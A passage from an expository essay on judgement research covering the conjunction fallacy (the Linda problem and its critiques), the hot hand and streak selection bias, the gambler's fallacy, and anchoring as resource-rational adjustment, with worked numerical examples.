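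Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argue in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* that the experimenters misunderstood the participants. In everyday speech, "probable" can mean plausible, credible or reasonable. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners expect what a speaker tells them to be relevant. Linda's description is irrelevant if "probable" has its mathematical meaning, because the conjunction rule is enough to compare the two statements. Readers therefore look for a meaning that makes the description relevant.

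Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, then asked them to explain "probability" to an imaginary participant who was not a native speaker. Fifteen of the 18 broke the rule, and 12 of those 15 offered no mathematical explanation of the word. The whole group gave 39 explanations, of which only 7 were mathematical.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The most common explanation, "possibility", does not justify the answer, because if Linda can be a feminist bank teller, she can be a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman had noted that the conjunction rule also holds in formal theories of possibility. "Plausibility" is a better justification. The students also explained the word after ranking the statements, so some may have been describing how they had just ranked them.

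A second experiment tested the idea more directly by having students in Salzburg judge how good an example Linda was of each group before they judged the probabilities. Someone who has just answered a question about resemblance will assume that the next question is about something else. The share breaking the rule fell from 88% to 59%, and among students who thought aloud it fell from 82% to 27%. The result fits Hertwig and Gigerenzer's account, but it also fits representativeness, because judging resemblance separately may help people notice that it differs from probability.

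Hertwig and Gigerenzer then varied the wording. When asked how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were feminist bank tellers, 13% of participants broke the conjunction rule. When the problem mentioned the same 200 women but asked for the probability that Linda, picked from them at random, belonged to each group, 67% broke it. When the problem left out the number 200 but still asked "how many", 16% did. Most of the drop in errors therefore came from asking "how many", and mentioning a group of women did little by itself. They also estimated that a little under half of the usual gap between the two formats arises because people estimate frequencies but rank probabilities, and estimating produces fewer errors.

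### An experiment designed by opponents

In these tests the same people judged both statements, so they could notice that one group contains the other. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1996 that when different people estimated each number, the average was higher for "bank tellers and active feminists" than for "bank tellers", even though the question asked for frequencies. Ralph Hertwig objected that "and" sometimes joins two groups instead of picking out their overlap, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". In an unpublished study in Munich, Hertwig asked students for estimates out of 1,000 women like Linda. The average estimates were 132 for bank tellers, 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", and 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". About 30% of those who read the version with "and" asked the experimenter which meaning to use.

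Kahneman and Hertwig then agreed to settle the matter together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) called this procedure adversarial collaboration. They designed the experiments jointly, Mellers collected the data, and each side could add one study after seeing the first results. They presented the method as new, but an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Edwin Locke, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had already done something similar.

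Both men expected the effect to disappear with the wording "who are". They disagreed about "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which is hard to read as meaning the two groups combined. Hertwig predicted that this phrase would remove the effect too, and Kahneman that it would not. Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda belonged to one of the groups. Some also judged unrelated groups, such as high school teachers.

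| Average estimate out of 100 | One unrelated group | No unrelated groups | Five unrelated groups, all ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Joined by "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Joined by "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

In the first experiment, which included one unrelated group, the effect appeared for all three wordings, including the one both men had expected to remove it. For the second, Hertwig suggested dropping the unrelated group, and the effect remained only for "and", as the ambiguity account predicts. For the third, Kahneman suggested adding five groups and asking people to rank them, and the effect reappeared for "and are". For a second character, James, an artistic rebel who might be a Republican, the effect was absent in the first experiment but appeared in the third.

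Kahneman had not expected the result for "and are". He proposed that comparing groups makes people think of a typical member, whereas judging one phrase alone makes them attend to its logic, but he admitted that this explanation came after the fact. Hertwig pointed out that adding the five groups had lowered the estimate for bank tellers from about 21 to 14 and had hardly changed the estimate for "and are". On this view, an experimenter can create or remove the effect by choosing what else people judge. Hertwig's point fits the third experiment but not the first, where people who also judged one unrelated group gave a much higher estimate for "and are" (40 against 22) and only a slightly higher one for bank tellers. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman accepted that some conditions override representativeness.

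Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the design with 1,032 people and a plan registered in advance. They compared the likely group, the unlikely group, and the two combined with either "and" or "and are". FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an online record of replications, reports mixed results. The effect appeared for Linda but not for James, and the Linda results did not support the idea that an ambiguous "and" causes it. The large sample makes chance an unlikely explanation for the Linda result. The effect's absence for James suggests that it depends heavily on the character.

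### Bets and clearer wording

Katya Tentori, a cognitive scientist at the University of Trento, and several co-workers tried to rule out the remaining misreadings. In *The conjunction fallacy*, Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004) gave participants three options, in effect "bank teller", "bank teller and feminist" and "bank teller and not feminist", so that people had no reason to take the first to mean the third. Sides, Osherson and colleagues replaced the word "probability" with bets in *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, and the fallacy was as common as before. In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson also used bets and reminded people that a bet on two events paid only if both happened, but the fallacy was still frequent. Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, used their critics' procedure for checking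 how people understood "and", and their results contradicted the critics' data.

*What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, a review of more than three decades of studies, concludes that ambiguous wording inflated the original rates of 80% to 90%. Even with careful wording, however, more than half of people's judgements can still break the rule if the story is suitable. In one early bet, Tversky and Kahneman offered $25 if a chosen sequence of colours appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. Most people chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence contains the shorter one and so can't be more likely. Hertwig and Gigerenzer have a good reply to this result. Someone who thought the order did not matter would have been right to choose the longer sequence, because two greens in six rolls are about twice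 as likely as one green in five.

Economists have tested whether the fallacy persists when people are rewarded for correct answers and can discuss the problem. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, gave the two-statement version to 361 students. Among those working alone, 58% were wrong without a reward and 33% were wrong when offered $4 for the correct answer. When students discussed the problem in threes before answering individually, 26% were wrong without the reward and 10% with it. Charness and colleagues concluded that the fallacy is of no serious concern to economics.

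That goes further than the evidence. The students who could win $4 also learned that there was a correct answer, which warned them not to rely on a first impression. Real payoffs without that hint had made little difference in the die experiment, where 65% chose the worse bet for real money and 62% chose it for imaginary money. If one person who saw the answer always convinced the others, a 33% error rate among individuals would leave fewer than 4% of groups of three in error, and the groups did worse than that.

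### Judging from a few samples

Sampling models accept that people's answers break the rule and explain how a sensible way of estimating probabilities could produce them. In these models people judge a probability from a few instances drawn from memory or imagination. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts call their version "probability theory plus noise". A person who wants to know how likely A is recalls some instances and counts those in which A holds. At each instance there is a chance d of a misreading, so that an A counts as a non-A or the reverse. If the true probability is p, the average estimate is

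p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

With d at 0.1, a true probability of 5% gives an average estimate of 14%, and one of 4% gives 13.2%. These averages are in the right order, but individual estimates vary around them, so the less likely event will often get the higher estimate. This variation alone cannot make most people commit the fallacy. Costello and Watts therefore assume that conjunctions involve more noise, since there are two events to misread. If d is 0.15 for the conjunction, its true probability of 4% gives an average estimate of 17.8%, which is higher than the 14% for the single event.

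Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater developed another version, the Bayesian sampler, in which nobody misreads anything. Raw proportions from small samples are often too extreme, since something that never happens in five imagined cases may still be possible. The person corrects for this by adding β imaginary cases in which the event happens and β in which it does not. Someone who counts S cases out of N then answers (S + β)/(N + 2β), and the average answer is

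(Np + β)/(N + 2β)

Suppose that β is 1 and that Linda has a 5% chance of being a bank teller and a 4% chance of being a feminist bank teller. A person who imagines ten cases when judging "bank teller" gives an average answer of (0.5 + 1)/12, or 12.5%. Combinations are harder to imagine, so the same person may manage only five cases for "feminist bank teller". The average answer is then (0.2 + 1)/7, or about 17%, so the conjunction looks likelier.

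The two formulas are identical if d equals β/(N + 2β), but Costello and Watts treat the error as interference in memory, while Zhu and colleagues treat it as a side effect of a correction. That correction makes estimates more accurate on average, provided that the probabilities people encounter are distributed roughly as it assumes, but it makes estimates worse for events as rare as Linda's job.

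Both models predict that errors will cancel in certain combinations of judgements. Probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B)

Each side has two terms, and each term is too high by d before shrinkage, so the two sides should still be equal on average. By contrast, P(A and B) + P(A and not B) should equal P(A), but the sum contains two errors and P(A) contains only one, so the sum should come out too high by d. Costello and Watts tested this by asking people to judge everyday events such as kinds of weather. As predicted, the difference between the two sides averaged close to zero for the balanced combinations, while the unbalanced sums were too high. This result is impressive because judging only by resemblance gives no reason to expect such a pattern.

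But the models also need conjunctions to be noisier than single events, which disturbs the cancellation. If d is the error for single events and d′ the error for both "and" and "or", the left side minus the right side is 2(d′ − d)(P(A) + P(B) − 1). This is zero only when P(A) and P(B) add up to 1. The average over a mixture of likely and unlikely events can therefore be near zero even if the errors do not cancel for each pair.

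The models differ over conditional probabilities, such as the chance of rain given that it is cold. In Costello and Watts's model, people divide one noisy count by another, whereas in the Bayesian sampler they imagine only cold days and apply the usual correction. In two experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the sampler predicted the average judgements better. In 2025 Jiaqi Huang, Jerome Busemeyer and colleagues tested the sampler against a model that combines sampling with rules of probability from quantum theory, using one of the largest sets of such judgements yet collected. They found that people systematically overestimate probabilities in a way that earlier models had not predicted.

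Linda is a harder case for sampling models. Suppose that 3% of women her age are bank tellers and 0.5% are feminist bank tellers. With the same β and the same numbers of samples as before, the Bayesian sampler gives 10.8% for bank teller and 14.6% for feminist bank teller. It predicts the fallacy even without the description, though almost nobody commits it then. To avoid this, sample sizes would have to change with the description, and nothing in the model explains why they would.

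Another experiment by Tentori and colleagues, described in the review chapter, raises a similar difficulty for explanations based on noise or small samples. Participants read that O. has a degree in violin performance and chose the most probable of three statements: O. is an expert mountaineer, O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons, or O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella. People agreed that O. was more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, yet 83% of the wrong answers went to the music lessons. If noise or small samples caused the fallacy, more of them should have gone to the umbrella. In a similar problem about a Swiss person, 79% of the wrong answers went to "can ski" and 21% to "has a driving licence".

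According to the chapter, people respond to how strongly the evidence supports the added detail. One measure of support is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A violin degree greatly raises the chance that someone teaches music, but it hardly affects the chance that they own an umbrella. This lets researchers measure representativeness separately from the fallacy, which answers part of Gigerenzer's complaint that representativeness was only a label. People also seem to be good at judging support. Tentori and colleagues surveyed 200 students at University College London about their habits and possessions, then asked other students to judge 56 arguments based on the answers. These students judged how far the evidence supported a claim more accurately than they judged the claim's probability, and their judgements of support changed less when they repeated the task about a week later.

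### Linda as a good guess

The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern think people answer the Linda problem as they would make a guess. A good guess must be likely to be true, but it must also be informative. Asked where a friend is on holiday, someone who is fairly sure of Italy will say "Italy", although "somewhere in Europe" is safer. In their account the value of a guess is

P × J^q

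where P is its probability, q is the share of the possible answers that it rules out, and J is how much the guesser cares about being informative. If J is 1, only the probability counts.

Linda may or may not be a bank teller and may or may not be a feminist, which makes four possible answers. "Bank teller" rules out two of them and "feminist bank teller" rules out three. With the probabilities of 5% and 4% used above and J set at 3, "bank teller" scores 0.05 × 3^0.5, or 0.087. "Feminist bank teller" scores 0.04 × 3^0.75, or 0.091, so it is the better guess even though it is less likely.

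Tversky and Kahneman considered a similar idea in 1983. They agreed that if someone asked what Linda was doing these days, "a feminist bank teller" could be the better reply. But they doubted that people took a request to rank probabilities in this way, and noted that the fallacy also occurs in numerical estimates and in bets, where an informative answer has no advantage. They accepted that a preference for informative statements could make the rule harder to notice. Dorst and Mandelkern's account needs the stronger claim that a habit of guessing carries over into tasks where it does not belong. The lower error rate when people bet on Linda supports this, since a bet rewards only the truth, but Sides and colleagues found no reduction.

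The umbrella is a problem for this account too. Owning an umbrella and giving music lessons each add one detail to the description of the mountaineer. The umbrella is more probable, so the formula makes it the better guess if both details answer the same question. The account fits the results only if participants think the question is what violinists do with their lives, which makes umbrellas irrelevant. Researchers could test this by telling participants in advance which question the statements are meant to answer.

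## The hot hand: when the researchers made the mistake

Many basketball players, coaches and fans believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made a few shots is more likely to make the next one. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky compared this belief with shooting records and called it a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". They judged it against a coin-toss model, in which a player's chance of a hit, which need not be 50%, is the same whatever came before. For thirty years the finding was a standard example of bias, and economists cited it to support models in which people draw overconfident conclusions from small samples. Then the economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo found a mistake in how the 1985 researchers had measured streaks.

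Gilovich and his colleagues first asked 100 fans about an imaginary player who makes half of all shots. On average the fans expected this player to make 61% of shots after a hit and 42% after a miss. For a player who makes 70% of free throws, the unopposed shots that follow a foul, they expected 74% after a hit and 66% after a miss.

The researchers found no sign of a hot hand in the games of the Philadelphia 76ers or the free throws of the Boston Celtics. But opponents guard a successful scorer more closely, so the main evidence came from an experiment without defenders. Twenty-six players from Cornell University's teams each took up to 100 shots from a distance at which they made about half. They made 49% after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses, a difference that chance could easily produce.

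Tversky and Kahneman had already proposed a reason for such a belief. They thought people expect even a short sequence to resemble a long one, with hits and misses well mixed. Real coins produce longer runs than this, so people take a run as evidence of something other than chance.

### Eight sequences of three flips

In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) explain the mistake with a fair coin. Someone flips it three times and writes down the result of every flip that comes straight after a head. Almost every researcher and student they asked thought the average share of heads among those results must be a half.

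| Sequence | Flips straight after a head | Heads among them | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | – | – |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

All eight sequences are equally likely, and six of them have a share to report. The average share is

(0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12

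or about 42%. The coin is still fair, since the table contains eight flips that follow a head and four of them are heads. The average falls below a half because each sequence counts equally, however many flips it contributes. HHH supplies two heads and has no more influence than HTT, which supplies a single tail. A head that follows a head creates another flip to write down, so heads gather in the sequences with the most entries, where each one counts for less. Miller and Sanjurjo call this the streak selection bias.

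They also turn it into a lottery ticket. The seller flips a fair coin four times and looks only at flips that follow a head. The ticket pays $10 if more than half of these are heads and nothing if fewer than half are. If exactly half are heads, or no flip follows a head, the seller starts again. The ticket is worth $4, not the $5 it seems to be worth, because only four of the ten sequences that don't lead to a restart pay out.

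The bias shrinks as sequences get longer and grows with the length of the streak. If a sequence of n flips contains m heads, the expected share of heads among flips that follow a head is (m − 1)/(n − 1). With 50 heads in 100 flips this is 49/99, because choosing a flip that follows a head uses up one of the 50 and leaves 49 among the other 99. That is only about half a percentage point below 50%. After five heads in a row, the expected share of heads in 100 flips of a fair coin is about 35%.

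Gilovich and his colleagues calculated each player's shooting percentages and then averaged them across players, so each player counted as one sequence. Someone who takes 100 shots with a constant 50% chance should appear to shoot 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses, but the Cornell players shot 4 points better.

When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected the figures player by player, leaving out one woman who never made three in a row, the average gap rose from 3 points to 13. Nineteen of the 25 players shot better after hits than after misses. For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the NBA was 12 points more accurate than the median one in 2015–16. Miller and Sanjurjo also compared the gap in each player's real sequence of shots with the gaps in shuffled versions of it. Shuffled sequences contain the same bias, so this test needs no correction, and it also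 indicated that players shot better after hits.

### How big is it?

The corrected figure of 13 points has a standard error of 4.7, so the true gap could plausibly lie anywhere from about 4 to 22. In *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (2019), Ritzwoller and Romano found that once they allowed for testing 26 people, only one player's sequence, that of Shooter 109, consistently departed from chance. He missed his first nine shots and soon afterwards made 16 out of 17, then missed 15 out of 18 and made the next 16 in a row. Without him, most of their tests of the whole group are no longer significant, though the comparison at the centre of the dispute, between shots after three hits and shots after three misses, still is. Removing him lowers Miller and Sanjurjo's average gap only from 13 points to about 11.

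Ritzwoller and Romano's stronger objection is that the experiment was too small. Suppose that half of all players shoot 3.8 points better than usual after three hits and 3.8 points worse after three misses, and that the rest never change. On their approximation, the number of shots needed for an 80% chance of detecting this is

((1.64 + 0.84) / (0.5 × 0.038))² ≈ 17,000

where 1.64 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms and 0.84 sets the 80%. The Cornell players took 2,515 shots. When so small an experiment does detect a modest effect, luck has usually exaggerated it. The other controlled studies, whose corrected gaps Miller and Sanjurjo report, fit that suspicion.

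| Players | Shots per player | Corrected gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Olympians, in a repeat of the Cornell experiment | 40 | 18 |
| Cornell teams, 1985 | 100 | 13 |
| NBA three-point contest | at least 100 | 8 |
| Former college players, 1979 | 540 | 7 |
| Spanish semi-professionals | 900 or more | 4 |

Every gap is positive, and the gaps shrink as the number of shots grows. Miller and Sanjurjo still think that such figures understate the hot hand, because some players who have made three in a row are merely lucky, and including them dilutes the effect of being truly "hot". They may be right, but a fan sees only the hits and so can use only the diluted effect.

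### From the contest to the game

In the three-point contest, elite players each take 25 undefended long-range shots in a minute, five from each of five spots. An earlier study of four contests found no hot hand, but its measures were open to the same bias. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Is it a Fallacy to Believe in the Hot Hand*, collected television broadcasts from 1986 to 2015 and found considerable evidence of a hot hand. According to Significance's *Has the hot hand effect finally been proven*, the contestants made 54% of their shots overall and 58% after three hits, and correcting for the bias widens that gap from four percentage points to six. According to the same article, the effect is real but tiny in ordinary play.

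Lantis and Nesson (2021), in *The Hot Hand in the NBA 3-Point Contest*, found that a hit raised the chance of making the next shot from the same spot by 5 to 10 percentage points. When the player moved to a new spot, a hit made no detectable difference to the first shot there. This was true even after three hits in a row, and even when the new spot was the same distance from the basket. The results suggest that players briefly get better at repeating one movement, which is much less than what fans mean by a hot hand. But only about 1,500 of the 9,160 shots were the first at a new spot, so the margin of error is roughly five percentage points either way, and the study could have missed a small hot hand that carries over between spots.

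Games are harder to study because players react to a hit. The scorer tends to take the next shot sooner and from further away, and the defenders move closer. *Capability and opportunity in hot shooting performance* describes an analysis by Bocskocsky and colleagues that found a small hot hand after adjusting for the difficulty of each shot. Lantis and Nesson (2021) analysed 12 seasons of data in *Hot Shots* and found no hot hand in ordinary shots. Players were less likely to score after longer streaks, and a team's expected points from its next shot fell after a hit.

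Pelechrinis and Winston (2022), in *The hot hand in the wild*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They trained a neural network to estimate the chance of making each shot from its distance, the nearest defender and other details, then compared 153 players' results with the estimates. Luck alone should make about eight players look streaky, but at least 24 did. The average player did 1.4 to 2.7 percentage points worse than expected after a run of hits. Even the streaky players may just have been exploiting a weak defender.

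The fans in 1985 were therefore right that streaks can help predict the next shot, but they probably overestimated the effect. They expected free-throw success to be 8 percentage points higher after a hit than after a miss. In real games, Lantis and Nesson found a difference of about 2 points, rising to 4.5 after three or four hits in a row. For ordinary shots the fans expected a difference of 19 points, but even in the three-point contest one hit adds only 5 or 6.

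Ritzwoller and Romano warn against relying on the survey, because people answer carelessly about imaginary players and the questions may have suggested a hot hand. Other evidence is more favourable to believers in the hot hand. In the Cornell experiment, the shooter and an observer placed small bets on each shot. Gilovich and his colleagues concluded that the bettors could not predict hits, but they had tested each bettor separately. Miller and Sanjurjo pooled the bets and found that players' hit rate was about 7 percentage points higher when the bettor had predicted a hit. The Spanish players ranked their teammates by how much they improved after three hits, and the rankings correlated well (0.6) with results the players had not seen.

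Observers may be able to tell which players get hot without knowing how hot they get, and neither bets nor rankings can be converted into an expected number of points. Ritzwoller and Romano propose asking observers for a probability before every shot and paying them for accuracy. Until someone does this on a large scale, the claim that fans overrate the hot hand rests mostly on 100 fans' answers about two hypothetical players.

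### Expecting a coin to balance out

People often make the opposite mistake about coins and roulette wheels. After a run of heads they feel that tails is due, although earlier flips don't affect the next one. Tversky and Kahneman explained this mistake, the gambler's fallacy, by the same belief that short sequences should look like long ones. The economists Matthew Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos showed in 2010 how this belief can lead people to expect one streak to end and another to continue. Someone who is sure that a coin is fair expects a streak to end. If a player's skill might vary, the same person finds the streak too long for chance and concludes that the player is hot. Without an account of when people expect each outcome, the explanation might seem to fit anything.

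The streak selection bias may explain why the gambler's fallacy persists despite experience. Miller and Sanjurjo point out that people tend to neglect sample size. Suppose someone watches many short sequences of coin flips and remembers the share of heads after a head in each, but not how many flips that share is based on. It will seem to them that heads follows heads less than half the time.

Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren had made a related argument in 2009. In the table of three flips, a head followed by a tail appears in four of the eight sequences, but two heads in a row appear in only three. Each pattern occurs four times in total, but two of the occurrences of HH are in the single sequence HHH. The difference grows with longer patterns. In 20 flips of a fair coin, HHHT appears at least once 75% of the time and HHHH only 48% of the time. Someone who has seen only short stretches of flips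 is therefore more likely to have seen HHHT than HHHH. Hahn and Warren concluded that the gambler's expectation reflects people's real experience of finite sequences, much as sampling models trace the errors about Linda to small samples.

Yanlong Sun, Ryan Tweney and Hongbin Wang replied the next year, and the disagreement was over what to count. In 20 flips, HHHH and HHHT each occur 1.06 times on average, so a person who counts every occurrence will find no difference on average. The patterns differ only in how much their occurrences bunch together. Hahn and Warren's calculation also doesn't apply to the gambler's bet. Betting before the first flip that HHHT will appear somewhere is better than betting on HHHH, but a gambler who waits for three heads and then bets on tails has no advantage.

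The calculation and the older account also lead to different predictions. HTHT looks more random than HHHT, but it takes an average of 20 flips to appear, compared with 16 for HHHT, because it overlaps with itself. People who had learned from experience should therefore judge HHHT more likely to turn up. In 2018 Stian Reimers, Chris Donkin and Mike Le Pelley asked people to judge how likely such sequences were to occur within a longer series of flips. The balance of heads and tails, the amount of alternation and how complex the sequence looked explained people's answers better than the true probabilities did. Short samples may help the gambler's fallacy survive, but Tversky and Kahneman's explanation fits these judgements better.

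## Anchoring: is a biased estimate worth the time it saves?

Someone who judges a probability from a few imagined cases gives up some accuracy to save time. Psychologists have analysed this trade-off most fully for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to the number a person started from. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, demonstrated anchoring by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations, and then estimated the actual percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who got 10 and 45% among those who got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the difference.

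The test works even if nobody knows the right answer. The wheel is just as likely to stop at 65 whatever the membership of the United Nations, so by Bayes' rule the number should not change anyone's beliefs, and the two groups should have given about the same median. Instead, anchors 55 points apart produced median estimates 20 points apart, so about 36% of the difference carried over. Psychologists call this percentage the anchoring index. Jacowitz and Kahneman later measured it for 15 quantities, using anchors from the low and high ends of other people's guesses, and found an average of about 50%.

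People also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman thought the students multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards, but not far enough.

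Anchoring has replicated better than many findings of its age. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the average effect at 0.825 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, this means that a random person from the high-anchor group gives a higher estimate than a random person from the low-anchor group about 72% of the time. The effect remained large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, but it was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or measured something different from the quantity in question. This suggests that some ordinary anchoring is reasonable, because a number that someone mentions in a question is often a hint.

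Two stronger claims about anchoring have held up less well. The first is that a number can pull an estimate just by being nearby, even if nobody compares it with the quantity being estimated. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021) rejects this claim, and notes that a meta-analysis and new experiments by David Shanks and colleagues had reached the same conclusion. The second is that some people are more prone to anchoring than others. Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, analysed more than 50,000 estimates and found that the usual measures of susceptibility are too unreliable for comparing people.

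### Stopping early

Resource rationality counts the time and effort of thinking as costs, so it allows a biased estimate to be the best one available. Lieder (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, worked out with Thomas Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman what this implies for anchoring. In their model a person makes an estimate as follows:

1. Start at the anchor.
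2. Consider a small random change, which is as likely to be upwards as downwards.
3. If the new value is more plausible than the current one, given what the person knows, move to it. If it is less plausible, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two plausibilities. A value half as plausible therefore wins half the time.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps and report the last value.

Statisticians use the same procedure, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, to draw samples from complicated probability distributions. After enough steps, the starting point no longer matters and each value turns up in proportion to its probability. The model is not meant to imply that the brain runs this algorithm. On this account, any method of gradual improvement with diminishing returns would lead to similar predictions.

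On average, each step removes roughly a fixed share of the remaining distance. If a is the anchor, x is the value that the person's knowledge points to, and r is the share of the distance that survives a step, then after t steps

average estimate ≈ a × r^t + x × (1 − r^t)

The best number of steps is the t that minimises

expected error after t steps + γ × t

where γ is the cost of one step, measured in the same units as the error.

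Suppose that someone's knowledge supports an estimate of 40%, the wheel stops at 72, each step of adjustment halves the remaining distance to 40, and the time spent on a step is as bad as 3 points of error. For simplicity, the table counts only the average distance from 40 as error and leaves out the random scatter of individual estimates.

| Steps | Average estimate | Distance left | Cost of time | Total cost |
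|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| 1 | 56 | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| 2 | 48 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 | 44 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| 4 | 42 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 5 | 41 | 1 | 15 | 16 |

The third step brings the estimate 4 points closer and takes time worth 3 points, so it is worth taking. The fourth would bring it only 2 points closer for the same amount of time. The person does best to stop at 44, and someone with the same knowledge who started from 8 would stop at 36. Both have used their time as well as they could, but their answers differ by 8 points because the wheel gave them different starting numbers.

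Some bias remains whenever the time spent thinking matters (γ > 0). Each further step closes (1 − r) of the remaining distance, and it stops being worthwhile once that gain falls below γ. A distance of up to γ / (1 − r) may then be left, which is 6 points in the example.

The derivation also assumes that the number of steps is fixed in advance, at whatever works best on average for the problems a person usually meets. Three steps leave an eighth of any distance, so an anchor twice as far away leaves twice the bias. If people could tell how far they had to go, they would take more steps from a distant anchor, and in the example they would end between 3 and 6 points from 40 however extreme the anchor was. Russo and Schoemaker's results fit a fixed number of steps better. They asked business students for the last three digits of their phone numbers, added 400, and asked whether Attila the Hun's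 defeat in Europe came before or after that year. The students' own estimates of the date rose steadily as the anchor increased from about 500 to about 1300.

The procedure ends with a single value, which may be enough to act on. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, observed that people often seem to decide from one or a few samples of what they believe, and argued that this can be the best policy when samples take time.

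A simple bet with two possible outcomes illustrates the argument. The chance of the first outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A person who knew the exact chance would win 75% of such bets on average, and a person who guessed blindly would win 50%. Someone who imagines the event once, in line with its true chance, and bets on the result wins 67%. Imagining it three times and betting on the more common result raises this only to 70%, and five times to 71%. If placing a bet takes as long as imagining ten cases, then in the time it takes to imagine 100 cases, someone who imagines one case per bet wins about 6.1 bets, and someone who imagines three wins about 5.4. Imagining three cases wins more only if placing a bet takes more than 39 times as long as imagining a case.

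### What the model predicts

Lieder and colleagues surveyed people's beliefs about the quantities used in earlier anchoring experiments. For most experiments, they then chose the step size and the penalty for each step that best fitted the results. With these values, the model predicted an average anchoring index of 53% for Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, compared with an observed average of 48%. It also predicted fairly well which questions would show the most anchoring (a correlation of 0.62).

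The same model also applies to anchors that people generate themselves. When asked for the boiling point of water on Mount Everest, many Americans recall 212°F and adjust downwards. In studies of such questions by Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich, people adjusted on average 81% of the distance from their own anchor to the correct value, as did the fitted model. When participants also had to remember a string of eight letters, their adjustment fell from 101% of the distance to 72%, compared with 102% and 83% in the model. Time pressure and alcohol also reduce adjustment, as one would expect if they make each step more burdensome.

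The model's best success is in explaining a puzzle about incentives. Epley and Gilovich found that paying people for accuracy made them adjust more from anchors they had generated themselves, but not from anchors the experimenter had supplied. They concluded that supplied anchors must work in some other way. One candidate is selective accessibility, the idea that comparing a quantity with a number brings to mind facts that fit the number.

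The model needs only one mechanism for both kinds of anchor. People know a good deal about the quantities for which they can find their own anchor, but very little about the others. When someone knows little, neighbouring values seem about equally plausible, so they step in the wrong direction nearly as often as in the right one, and extra steps achieve little. The researchers took the number of steps from the questions with self-generated anchors and the step size from Jacowitz and Kahneman's data, then applied both to supplied anchors. The model predicted 44% adjustment with or without incentives. This is stronger evidence than the earlier matches, because the researchers had not fitted the model to those answers.

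The model predicted the sizes of the effects less accurately. For self-generated anchors, incentives increased adjustment by 33 percentage points, while the model predicted 13. In a study by Joseph Simmons and colleagues, incentives reduced anchoring by 8%, while the model predicted 42%. The model correctly predicted that incentives would help more when the experimenter told people whether the true value was above or below the anchor, but it predicted a difference of about 6 points, and the observed difference was 21.

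The anchor is also an input to the model, so the model by itself cannot justify starting from a number on a wheel. Lieder and his co-authors argue that people reasonably expect the numbers in a question to be relevant, much as Grice's listeners do in the Linda problem, and that a supplied number may be better than a person's own guess. In their survey, people's unaided estimates of the date of Attila's defeat averaged about 954. The correct year is 451, and most of the anchors based on phone numbers were closer to it. These points explain why people habitually use supplied numbers, but they do little to justify using them when participants have just watched the wheel spin.

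### A month's income for the right answer

If people stop thinking because it takes time, they should think longer and be more accurate when errors matter more. In the worked example, making errors matter 100 times as much relative to time would reduce the penalty for each step from 3 points to 0.03. The best number of steps would rise from 3 to 10, and the remaining bias would shrink from 4 points to 0.03.

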